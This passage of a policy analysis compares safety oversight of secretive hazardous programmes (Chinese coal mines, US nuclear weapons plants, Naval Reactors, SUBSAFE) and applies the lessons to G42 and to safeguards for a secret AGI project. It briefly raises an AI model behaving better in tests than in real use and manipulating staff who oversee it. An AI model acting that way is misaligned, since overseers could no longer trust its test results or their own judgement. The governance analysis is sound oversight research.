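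Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, held ownership constant by studying only large state mines. In March 1998 the central government handed management of these mines to the provinces. In February 2001 it set up a national agency for coal mine safety and took supervision back. Using data from 1995 to 2005, Jia and Nie compared death rates during the three years of provincial control with those in the years before and after.

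Death rates rose sharply under provincial control. Higher production doesn't explain the increase, because death rates tended to be lower when production was higher. Jia and Nie blame collusion, in which mine managers paid local officials to allow dangerous but profitable methods. They had no direct measure of bribery, so they checked whether the vice-governor in charge of safety in each province was a native of it. A native would have more friends there and would find it easier to make a secret deal. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native vice-governor.

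This evidence is indirect, since many honest officials work in their home provinces. The coal industry was also in a slump in the late 1990s, which may have led mines to cut spending on safety, but a slump alone wouldn't explain why the vice-governor's birthplace mattered. The later journal version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), describes provincial control as "correlated with" higher death rates.

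They also found lower death rates in provinces where people bought more newspapers, even though the Chinese state owned the press. Their explanation is that a dictatorship can use newspapers to monitor its local officials. They call this finding very preliminary because circulation is a crude measure of how closely journalists cover mines.

Since then China's mines have become much safer. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, dates the improvement from 2003 and considers it almost impossible that false statistics account for it. Wright attributes some of it to economic growth, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the industry, so regulation doesn't explain all of it. But the reforms did fix an obvious conflict in the old coal ministry, which had been responsible for both producing more coal and keeping miners safe.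 The safety regulator became a full ministry in 2005.

Pressure from above also has limits. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* found that coal mine deaths in one Chinese city tended to rise and fall with deaths in other cities in the same province, even distant ones, but not with deaths across the provincial border. Officials in the same province compete for promotion, so how hard each one works on safety seems to depend on how well the others do. Tahnoon has no obvious rivals for promotion.

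### Companies that soldiers run

Armed forces in several countries own large civilian businesses, which resemble G42 more than a city waterworks does. The available evidence on these businesses covers their finances rather than their safety.

Egypt's military companies sell fuel, food and cement, among other things. Under the constitution, the entire budget of the armed forces appears in the state budget as a single figure, so members of parliament can't use it to see how any of the companies is doing. In December 2022, as part of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the government promised that military companies would submit their accounts to the finance ministry, as other state firms do. The government made this promise only under pressure from a foreign lender, much as G42 accepted monitoring only because the United States controlled chip exports.

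In Pakistan, the Fauji Foundation, a welfare trust for former soldiers supervised by the defence ministry, has a large stake in Fauji Fertilizer. Fauji Fertilizer is listed on the country's stock exchange, so it has to publish audited accounts. A company controlled by a security establishment can therefore meet ordinary financial disclosure rules, at least if it makes fertiliser and wants outside investors. G42's talks about selling shares could lead to similar disclosure if the buyers insist on it. But financial auditors would not normally check whether a company's latest model can attack a power grid.

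### The OECD's guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the main international standard for running state firms. The latest version, *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), acknowledges several of the problems described above, including that managers may not have to fear bankruptcy or a takeover and that regulators run into friction when they act against companies their own government controls. It also warns of the opposite problem, an owner so distant that the managers serve themselves.

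The guidelines are voluntary, and the UAE is not an OECD member. Whether G42 is a state-owned enterprise is also debatable. The OECD's definition includes companies that a government controls without holding most of the shares, for instance by choosing most of the board. But it is unclear from public evidence whether Tahnoon controls G42 for the state, his family or himself. If he controls it privately, G42 falls outside the definition, although the conflict between his roles is just as serious.

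The guidelines are still a useful test, because they set out what governments themselves have agreed is good practice.

| What the OECD recommends | G42's public arrangements | Does G42 comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ownership separate from regulation and policymaking | Tahnoon chairs both G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI council | No |
| Keep politicians off the board if they can influence the firm's operating conditions | Tahnoon is national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | No |
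| Choose an independent chair who is not also chief executive | Tahnoon and Peng Xiao hold separate posts, but Tahnoon is a public official | Half |
| Appoint enough independent board members | All seven people named at the 2025 year-end meeting have ties to G42, the state or an investor | Apparently not |
| Publish the ownership and voting structure | The size of Tahnoon's stake is not clear from public sources | Apparently not |
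| Publish foreseeable risks and how the firm manages them | G42 has published a safety framework and a report, but no risk assessments | Partly |
| Have internal auditors who report directly to the board | G42 promises internal audits, but SaferAI gave it only 25% for them | Unclear |

The result on independent members depends on how strictly one reads the OECD's definition, which excludes public officials and people whose links to the company, its management or its major shareholders could bias their judgement. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake both represent investors, but they may well be more willing to argue with Tahnoon than a retired Emirati professor with no such links. Being hard to intimidate may matter more for safety than formal independence.

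The OECD wrote the guidelines mainly to make state firms efficient and to stop them from competing unfairly, so a company could follow all of them and still build a dangerous model. For example, the yearly outside audit they call for covers financial statements. The rule on separating ownership from regulation is the most relevant to safety, and it is also the one best supported by the evidence from the coal mines.

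### From coal mines to AI

All these studies rely on measurable harms. Mines and factories kill people every year, and inspectors can measure the pollution in a water sample and compare it with a legal limit. Researchers could therefore find out which companies were worse, and the Chinese government could punish officials who missed their targets. Nobody can do this yet for the worst dangers from AI. If the UAE set G42 a limit on catastrophes, the company would stay within it until the first catastrophe happened, so the limit would not show beforehand whether the company was careful.

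The violation in these studies most relevant to AI safety is failing to test water or report the results. A utility can do this without anyone falling ill, just as a developer can skip a test on a model that turns out to be harmless. Konisky and Teodoro consider this violation a better sign of how well a utility is managed than contamination, which can come from a polluted river the utility doesn't control. It was also the violation on which public utilities did worst compared with private ones. If state-run AI developers behave the same way, the early signs will be late, incomplete or missing tests, which outsiders would have trouble spotting at a developer that keeps its tests secret.

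The private companies in these studies are also a poor match for private AI developers. American power companies face inspections, detailed legal limits and substantial fines. An AI company in California risks at most $1 million for each breach of the state's safety law, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. State firms look worse in these studies partly because regulators have real power over private ones. Until regulators have similar power over private AI developers, state control may make less difference in AI than it did in water or electricity.

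A soft budget might even help an AI developer be careful. G42 could afford to delay a model for six months if Abu Dhabi covered the cost, while a start-up might run out of money. Local officials in China got better at preventing deaths when their promotions depended on it, which suggests that whether the developer used that time would depend on whether someone above it rewarded caution.

Personal influence has the largest effects in these studies. Public ownership was associated with 9 to 29 per cent more violations in the American data, while having a well-connected executive was associated with two to three times as many deaths in the Chinese data. The comparison is rough because the figures measure different things in different countries, but it suggests that G42's regulators in Abu Dhabi would be about as timid as before if the company sold half its shares to American investors and kept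 the same chairman.

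## How did secret nuclear programmes handle their own hazards?

Unlike the companies in those studies, the American nuclear weapons programme worked in secret. The federal agencies that owned its factories also judged whether they were safe, an arrangement known as self-regulation.

The American nuclear programme is a useful comparison because one part of it had a bad safety record and another had a good one. Its weapons factories contaminated land in several states and made workers ill. During the same decades, another office built reactors for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, which by the Navy's account have never had a reactor accident. Both operations were state-owned, served the military and kept much of their work secret, so those features alone can't explain the difference.

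### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. The commission hired the contractors who made bomb material, set the radiation limits for their workers and decided what the public could know. In 1954 Congress also asked it to promote civilian nuclear power and to license civilian reactors.

Officials sometimes used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947 an officer at the commission told staff to classify documents that referred to experiments on people and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Negligent practices at the weapons sites contributed to cancer and other illnesses among workers, according to studies that ProPublica cites.

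The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and policing nuclear power became public in the early 1970s. A reactor core can melt if it loses its cooling water, so civilian plants had emergency systems to flood it. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970, the emergency water failed to reach the heated core. The commission issued interim rules and defended them as adequate, but several of its own specialists expressed doubts in testimony at hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year.

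Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while a separate agency took over research and weapons. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

After the reform, the department still both ran the weapons factories and decided whether they were safe. At Hanford in Washington state, for example, it operated a plutonium reactor without the kind of containment building that commercial reactors needed. It shut the reactor down in January 1987, nine months after the Chernobyl accident.

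### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Plutonium shavings can catch fire in air. In September 1957 a fire burned through a building's filters and released plutonium, and officials did not warn nearby residents. A second large fire, in May 1969, was at the time one of the most expensive industrial accidents in American history.

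Outside scientists were the first to show that plutonium had spread beyond the plant's fence. After the 1969 fire, a group led by the chemist Edward Martell tested soil nearby and found much more plutonium than fallout from weapons tests could explain. The commission, whose staff had known about the leaks, replied that most of it came from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years.

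Environmental regulators had little power over the weapons plants until 1984. The Department of Energy had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from ordinary hazardous waste law. That year, a federal judge in Tennessee rejected the argument in a case about the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

On 6 June 1989 more than seventy agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crimes. They got past the armed guards by arranging a meeting with managers on the pretext of discussing a threat from activists. The FBI's warrant application quoted a 1986 memo in which Department of Energy staff had called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal". The department had therefore known about the problem for about three years, but it also needed the plutonium cores that the plant made for nuclear weapons.

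The plant stopped production later that year and never resumed it. Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury had wanted individuals charged as well, but prosecutors charged none. The cleanup ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

### The Safety Board

In September 1988, eight months before the raid, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an outside body to watch the weapons plants. It has five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three members can belong to one party, and none can have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors.

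The Board has a little over a hundred staff, mostly engineers and scientists. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) that they oversee more than 150 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work full-time at five of the sites. The Board also investigates safety allegations from workers, some of whom would otherwise have to rely on whistleblower laws.

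The table follows the *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2021).

| What the Board might want | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| To see a document, building or employee | The energy secretary must give "prompt and unfettered access", but may refuse a person who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information |
| To get a written report | The Board can set a requirement that binds the secretary, even for classified information |
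| To question a witness | The Board can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it |
| To change how a plant operates | The Board can only recommend a change |
| To stop the construction of an unsafe plant | The Board may not delay or prevent construction |
| To punish a violation | The Board has no such power |
| To check the design of weapons, their transport or naval reactors | These are outside its remit |

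A recommendation still puts pressure on the department. The Board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version, except for any classified parts, and the secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. If the secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat or revise it, and the secretary must publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan and should carry it out within a year.

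The secretary can also declare an accepted recommendation impracticable because it costs too much or would interfere with meeting the required number of weapons. If the danger is imminent or severe, the president decides, so the final decision always rests with someone who also wants the weapons.

DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes some of the Board's results. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, the department replaced ceilings because debris might have fallen on a weapon and set off an explosion. The Board's staff also asked whether other projects were using cast-iron pipe fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes. Designers found some in the plans for a new plutonium plant and removed them before any were installed. Agencies use budget requests to advertise their successes, but these examples are specific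 enough for others to check.

### Hanford's waste treatment plant

Hanford made most of the plutonium in the American arsenal and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. In 2000 the Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the subcontractor URS, managed the plant's research.

Tamosaitis worried that heavy particles might settle at the bottom of the tanks in which the plant would mix the waste. Enough plutonium might then collect to start a nuclear chain reaction, or hydrogen might build up and explode. The designers had put some of the tanks in sealed rooms that nobody could enter for repairs during the plant's 40-year life.

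Part of Bechtel's fee depended on closing the mixing problem by the end of June 2010. On 1 July, Tamosaitis presented a list of about fifty unresolved issues. His employer removed him from the project the next day and later gave him a basement office and little to do.

He wrote to the Safety Board, whose investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Board found a flawed safety culture in which managers at both the department and the contractor discouraged technical dissent, and it issued Recommendation 2011-1 on 9 June 2011. Steven Chu, then energy secretary, accepted the recommendation but disputed some of the findings. In January 2012 the department's own safety office also reported that many employees were reluctant to challenge managers.

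The mixing problem was real, and in 2012 the department stopped work on parts of the plant to resolve it and other technical questions. The estimated cost rose from $4.3 billion in 2000 to $12.3 billion in 2006 and $16.8 billion in 2016. The plant made its first glass from radioactive waste in October 2025, using only the less radioactive part. The estimated cost had already nearly tripled before Tamosaitis gave his warning, so nobody can tell how much money managers would have saved by welcoming it.

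The Board took eleven months to complete its investigation and had no power to reinstate Tamosaitis. URS dismissed him in 2013, and its new owner settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million in 2015. But the Board did establish what had happened on a project where both the customer and the contractor wanted the question closed.

### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. ProPublica reported that the order limited the Board's access to sensitive information and required officials to speak to the Board "with one voice". The watchdog group POGO pointed out in comments to the Board that the order also defined the public as people beyond a site's boundary. Under that definition, the Board's job would not have included protecting workers inside the site.

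The department had a reasonable complaint about the older manual that the order replaced. The manual let the Board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the law does not give it. The deputy secretary argued that the manual had blurred the distinction between the department, which owns and regulates its plants, and the Board, which is an outside adviser. But the department wrote the new order without collaborating with the Board, and the order did much more than correct the manual.

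Congress settled most of the dispute in December 2019. It extended the Board's protection to employees and contractors, allowed the secretary to refuse access only on the two grounds in the table, and required both sides to report refusals to Congress every six months. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and four months later the GAO concluded that the original had been inconsistent with the law even before Congress changed it.

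The Board won its dispute with the department over access, but it took almost four years and an act of Congress. The two agencies signed an agreement in February 2022. The department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication.

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that only Patricia Lee remained after acting chairman Thomas Summers left that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer the department little more than nonbinding advice. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the power to demand reports, according to ExchangeMonitor.

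The 2019 law that protected the Board's access also made this shortage more likely. It stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) noted. The law makes an exception if a departure would cause the Board to lose its quorum, but this didn't cover Summers because the Board had already lost it. The president must nominate replacements or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but faces no penalty for leaving the seats empty.

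The Board's access then deteriorated quickly. DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the Board had met no refusals in the first half of 2025. DNFSB (2026) reported delays in the second half, but still no formal refusals.

On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent a memo to the managers of the department's sites. They told staff not to give the Board draft rules, and to refer any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters before answering it. They argued that the Board is only an adviser, that many buildings at the sites are not defence nuclear facilities, and that the law excludes weapon safety from the Board's work.

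In a letter of 29 April, DNFSB (2026) replied that the law entitles the Board to whatever information the Board considers necessary. It also noted that the memo left out the next sentence of the clause on weapons, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The Board has the stronger argument, because Congress rejected a reading similar to the memo's in 2019. The letter listed twelve unmet requests.

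One of them concerned the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. The Board had asked for 33 documents, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes the weapons, had held two meetings about the testers. On 11 March, a day after the memo's date, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

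By July the Board had counted eight outright refusals in six months. DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history" and that it had been unable to review the testers. NNSA had also refused to hand over the technical reasoning behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying the documents were for internal use. Nobody outside the department can now check whether those exemptions are sensible.

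Greg Sosson, one of the memo's signatories, gave a presentation titled *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* the day after the Board's April letter. He said the department typically sends the Board more than 3,000 documents a year (Sosson, 2026). However, a department can send that many routine documents and still withhold the few that explain why it waived a rule.

In late November the dispute continued, and the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, where the department experiments with nuclear materials (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). The public also sees less, because in July the Board suspended many of its regular reports on the sites (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*).

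All this has happened while the department is trying to build weapons faster, including by making at least 80 plutonium cores a year, which Rocky Flats used to produce. In August it announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four. The department presents the changes as a shift from following procedures to being accountable for results. In a letter of 20 November on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), the signatories asked the department's inspector general to find out whether anyone had assessed the safety effects. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) treats the project as a return to the government's Cold War practice of shielding the plants from outsiders to maximise production.

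There is no public proof that the refusals have caused an accident. SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) links to the group's reports of a 28 October fire at a Savannah River Site laboratory in South Carolina. The group, which campaigns against the site's operators, says that the fire released radioactivity and that the Board had warned about fire suppression there. That would be a case of ignored advice rather than refused access.

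The department cooperated with the Board for most of three decades, which shows that outsiders can inspect secret and dangerous work. But the Board's opponents were able to weaken it through empty seats and a five-page memo, without repealing the law.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department, designs the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers. It also sets the rules for operating, refuelling and scrapping them. The Safety Board has never had authority over Naval Reactors, which therefore regulates itself even more completely than the weapons plants do.

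Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve Rickover's system, and Congress later made the order permanent. The director serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers spend in one post, so a director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in charge when it causes trouble. The long term also means that an admiral who dislikes a director's refusal can't wait a year for a more lenient successor.

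The long term at Naval Reactors protects an engineer from people who want the capability. Sheikh Tahnoon has held his security post even longer, but his tenure protects the person who wants it.

The director also has technical authority, the final say on what is safe. A fleet commander can send a submarine to the Arctic but can't change the procedure for starting its reactor. Naval Reactors' representatives in the shipyards report to its headquarters, not to the shipbuilder. This arrangement separates the person who judges the reactor from those who need the ship at sea, but the director also manages the budget for developing reactors, so safety is not fully separate from development.

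Operators must prove their competence before they run a ship's reactor. They spend months in classrooms and then train on a working reactor or a simulator. Roughly once a year, examiners board each ship and watch the crew handle simulated emergencies. If the crew does badly enough, the ship can lose permission to operate its reactor until the crew improves.

Naval Reactors reports more than 7,500 reactor-years of operation and over 170 million miles at sea without a reactor accident. It keeps these figures itself, and much of the evidence is classified, so they deserve some suspicion, but there are outside checks. In 1991 the GAO examined the programme's laboratories and training sites and found no significant deficiencies, after years of criticising the Department of Energy's other plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval reactor designs as an adviser. Japan and other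 countries that the ships visit test the water in their harbours. The Navy would also have struggled to hide a meltdown on a ship with a hundred or more people aboard.

The programme has had smaller failures. In 2007 sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and forged the records, and the Navy removed the captain. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that USS *Houston* had leaked tiny amounts of radioactivity for about two years, including in Japanese ports. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site. The sailors in the first and third cases faked written proof of their work or knowledge, which is a risk in any system that depends on such proof.

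### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off Massachusetts, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room. The reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine back to the surface.

The Navy had already been warned during *Thresher*'s last overhaul, when shipyard workers used ultrasound, a new technique, to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, about 420 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. But the yard ran the tests only to the extent that they didn't delay the ship, and it let *Thresher* sail.

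The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme that December. Its only aims are to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if water gets in. For every part that matters to these aims, the shipyard must hold what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a record of measurements or tests that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound doesn't count. If the record is missing, the yard must treat the joint as defective, even if it is probably fine.

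SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. Programme managers control the money and the schedule. Engineers with technical authority set the standards and decide whether to allow an exception. A separate safety office checks that everyone has followed the rules. A manager who is running late can choose only among options the engineers find acceptable, even if another would be cheaper. Auditors inspect the shipyards regularly and each submarine before it goes to sea.

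Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 crew and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now instead of one. SUBSAFE probably accounts for a large part of the difference, though the fleet has also shrunk and its technology has improved.

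The audits have missed serious fraud. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, who ran the laboratory at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The auditors checked her certificates but repeated too few of the tests to catch the fraud, and she had altered the results for more than 240 castings before a colleague noticed. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million, and a court sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison. No submarine sank as a result, partly because designers allow for steel weaker than specified.

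### Why the records differ

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the official investigators recommended the US Navy's Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE programmes to NASA as examples. They were impressed that the people who could waive a technical rule were not the people responsible for meeting the schedule. Rocky Flats and Hanford lacked this separation. The Department of Energy managers who had to deliver plutonium cores at Rocky Flats and a finished waste plant at Hanford also decided whether a safety objection was serious enough to stop work.

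The programmes also differed in whom an accident would harm, and when. A submarine's crew lives within a few dozen metres of the reactor, and a single meltdown in a foreign harbour might have ended the nuclear fleet, so Rickover had a strong personal interest in preventing accidents. Plutonium from Rocky Flats in the soil near Denver could cause cancers decades later in people who might never learn why, and a manager at the plant could expect to retire before anyone measured the harm.

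Good physics was not enough to prevent fatal accidents in secret nuclear programmes. In January 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod out too far. The Soviet navy relied on the same physics, under even greater secrecy, and had several fatal reactor accidents. Eight men on the submarine K-19 died within weeks of a coolant leak in July 1961, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 killed ten in 1985.

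This evidence comes from one very successful programme whose founder, Rickover, was unusually stubborn and personally interviewed officers before admitting them. It is hard to know how much of the programme's safety record is due to its rules and how much to him. The programme has kept that record for more than forty years since he left, which favours the rules as the explanation.

### Reactors and AI models

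Naval engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get if its cooling pumps stop, and they can check a sailor's radiation dose against a legal limit, but AI developers still have no comparable calculations or limits.

Engineers can also use a long operating record to estimate an upper limit on the risk. If there have been no failures in *n* independent trials, the chance of failure in each trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 7,500 reactor-years without an accident, this puts the chance of an accident below about 1 in 2,500 per reactor each year. The figure is approximate because the Navy has changed its designs over time.

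If an AI developer tests a model 3,000 times for one dangerous behaviour and never sees it, the chance of that behaviour is below 1 in 1,000 per request, by the same formula. A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't behave better in tests than in real use. And the developer may replace the model within months, before it has a long record.

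Hanford's waste plant is in some ways a closer match for AI than a submarine is. The waste varied from tank to tank, nobody had built such a plant before, and Bechtel was still designing it during construction. There was no settled standard to apply, so safety depended largely on whether managers would listen to an engineer who thought the design might fail.

Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a problem at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, because a dangerous model on a secret computer leaves nothing outside the site for them to test. At Rocky Flats, Martell could test soil outside the fence without anyone's permission.

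The table separates the parts of the naval and Safety Board systems that rely on reactor physics, measurable limits or a long operating record from those that don't.

| Mechanism | Does it depend on those facts? | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed term for the safety chief | Hardly | The chief can still refuse, but if harm appears only after eight years, a successor takes the blame |
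| Technical authority separate from schedule | Partly | The engineers can still say no, but managers can dismiss this as opinion because there is no agreed limit |
| Proof before work proceeds | Heavily | Developers can prove that they ran a test, but not that a model which passed is safe |
| Routine audits | Partly | Auditors can find missing or forged records, but can't tell whether the required tests were the right ones |
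| Exams and emergency drills | Partly | Staff can practise for known emergencies, such as a theft of weights, but not for failures nobody has imagined |
| Safety margins in the design | Heavily | Engineers can't leave a margin below a breaking point they don't know |
| Resident inspectors with clearances | Hardly | Inspectors can still read files and talk to staff, if the developer lets them in |

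## Which safeguards could work inside a secret AI developer?

Resident inspectors with security clearances and a safety chief with a long fixed term are the parts of the nuclear system that depend least on physics, so they should transfer best to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to design such safeguards for a secret AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and imagined that the US government had merged all AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether that would be wise.

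Four of the seven features in her design determine whether a warning gets through and stops anything: required reports, pauses, a board with binding authority, and internal audit with a separate risk team. The other three prepare the project for foreign crises, treaties and AI that does its own research.

### Reports that managers can't postpone

The people who work directly with a model will usually be the first to notice a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to take away their managers' choice about whether to pass the news on. Technical teams would have to report:

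- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
- each time the project raises a model's effective compute by a set factor;
- whenever a model shows an ability on a list that the project wrote beforehand.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. When she wrote, OpenAI's rule was to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A project that raised effective compute 64-fold would have to report six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

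An ability should trigger a report well before it is serious enough to trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to react. Each report would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk team, so that no single manager could suppress it.

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for emergencies is the Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent national security warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the NSA could send it on. The NSA's system delivered the message to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in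 under ten minutes.

State AI laws give developers much longer to report incidents. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

CRITIC carries warnings about other countries, which a president wants to hear, but he might not welcome a warning that his own project has built something dangerous. Delivering that warning faster would not make it more welcome. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the NSA could also run an AI version of CRITIC, but the NSA is a customer for hacking models, so it should not be the only body able to forward its warnings.

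*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a closer precedent for reporting unwelcome news. In May 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, sent a memo ordering every employee to tell him about any activity that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. The resulting file ran to nearly 700 pages and described surveillance of Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. People in a secret agency will evidently report on it if its director asks them to. But Congress began its main investigations only in 1975, after the *New York Times* exposed the domestic spying.

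Less urgent disagreements need a different channel. At some agencies, employees can use a dissent channel only to tell leaders that they disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, which aims to settle the dispute. A three-person panel reviews the case, ideally made up of technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, internal auditors could sit on the panel, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Walter Tamosaitis, the engineer at Hanford, had to write to an outside board to get that kind of hearing.

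### Who can stop the work

Under this design, even a junior employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by calling a duty officer, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and avoid contact with the model during their turns, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt through the duty officer.

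Toyota has a similar rule, under which any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it.

A spy could sabotage the project with false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause and the auditors or risk team would review the request quickly. She worries that this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours. False alarms would also cause fairly little delay. Halting a 90-day training run for an hour every week would delay it by about 13 hours, or 0.6 per cent, plus the time needed to restart.

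It may be hard to get people to use their power to stop work. A Toyota worker who stops the line can point to a loose bolt, while an AI engineer may have only one strange test result as evidence. The safeguard also depends on the duty officer, and a manager who wanted no interruptions could appoint someone compliant. The project could reduce that risk by keeping two officers on duty, either of whom could act alone.

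The project would also stop at planned checkpoints: before and after the main training, before anyone inside used the model, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. If the tests were inconclusive, the project would not move past the checkpoint.

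### A board that has to say yes

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only recommend changes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board appointed in the same way, but wants Congress to give it binding authority over the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Its members would be civilians who understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, by contrast, took advice from four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations were not binding.

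A board that has to approve each step would also be harder to weaken through neglect. The Energy Department has kept making weapons while the nuclear board has had no quorum. If a president let the AI board lose its quorum, nobody could approve the next training run and his own project would stop. This would work only if Congress barred other officials from approving runs in the board's place.

The board would rule on technical safety but not on how to use AI against an adversary. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed this division to keep the board from becoming too powerful, but admits that it isn't clear-cut. A president who expected to lose a board vote could call the decision strategic and make it himself.

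The board might also come to share the project's views. Few people know enough to judge these risks, and many of them work for AI developers. The project might hire most of that group. The board would also rely on the project's staff for information. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit board members from CAISI, from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test military technology. Requiring a supermajority also offers some protection. If a board of five needed four votes to proceed, two sceptical members could block a step even if the other three always agreed with the project.

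An oversight board's legal independence matters more than its voting rule. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites what happened to OpenAI's board as a warning that an oversight board is only as strong as its protection against being disbanded or overruled. Sheikh Tahnoon could appoint a board of excellent scientists at G42 and promise to obey it, but the promise would be binding only under a law he couldn't change, enforced by a court he couldn't overrule.

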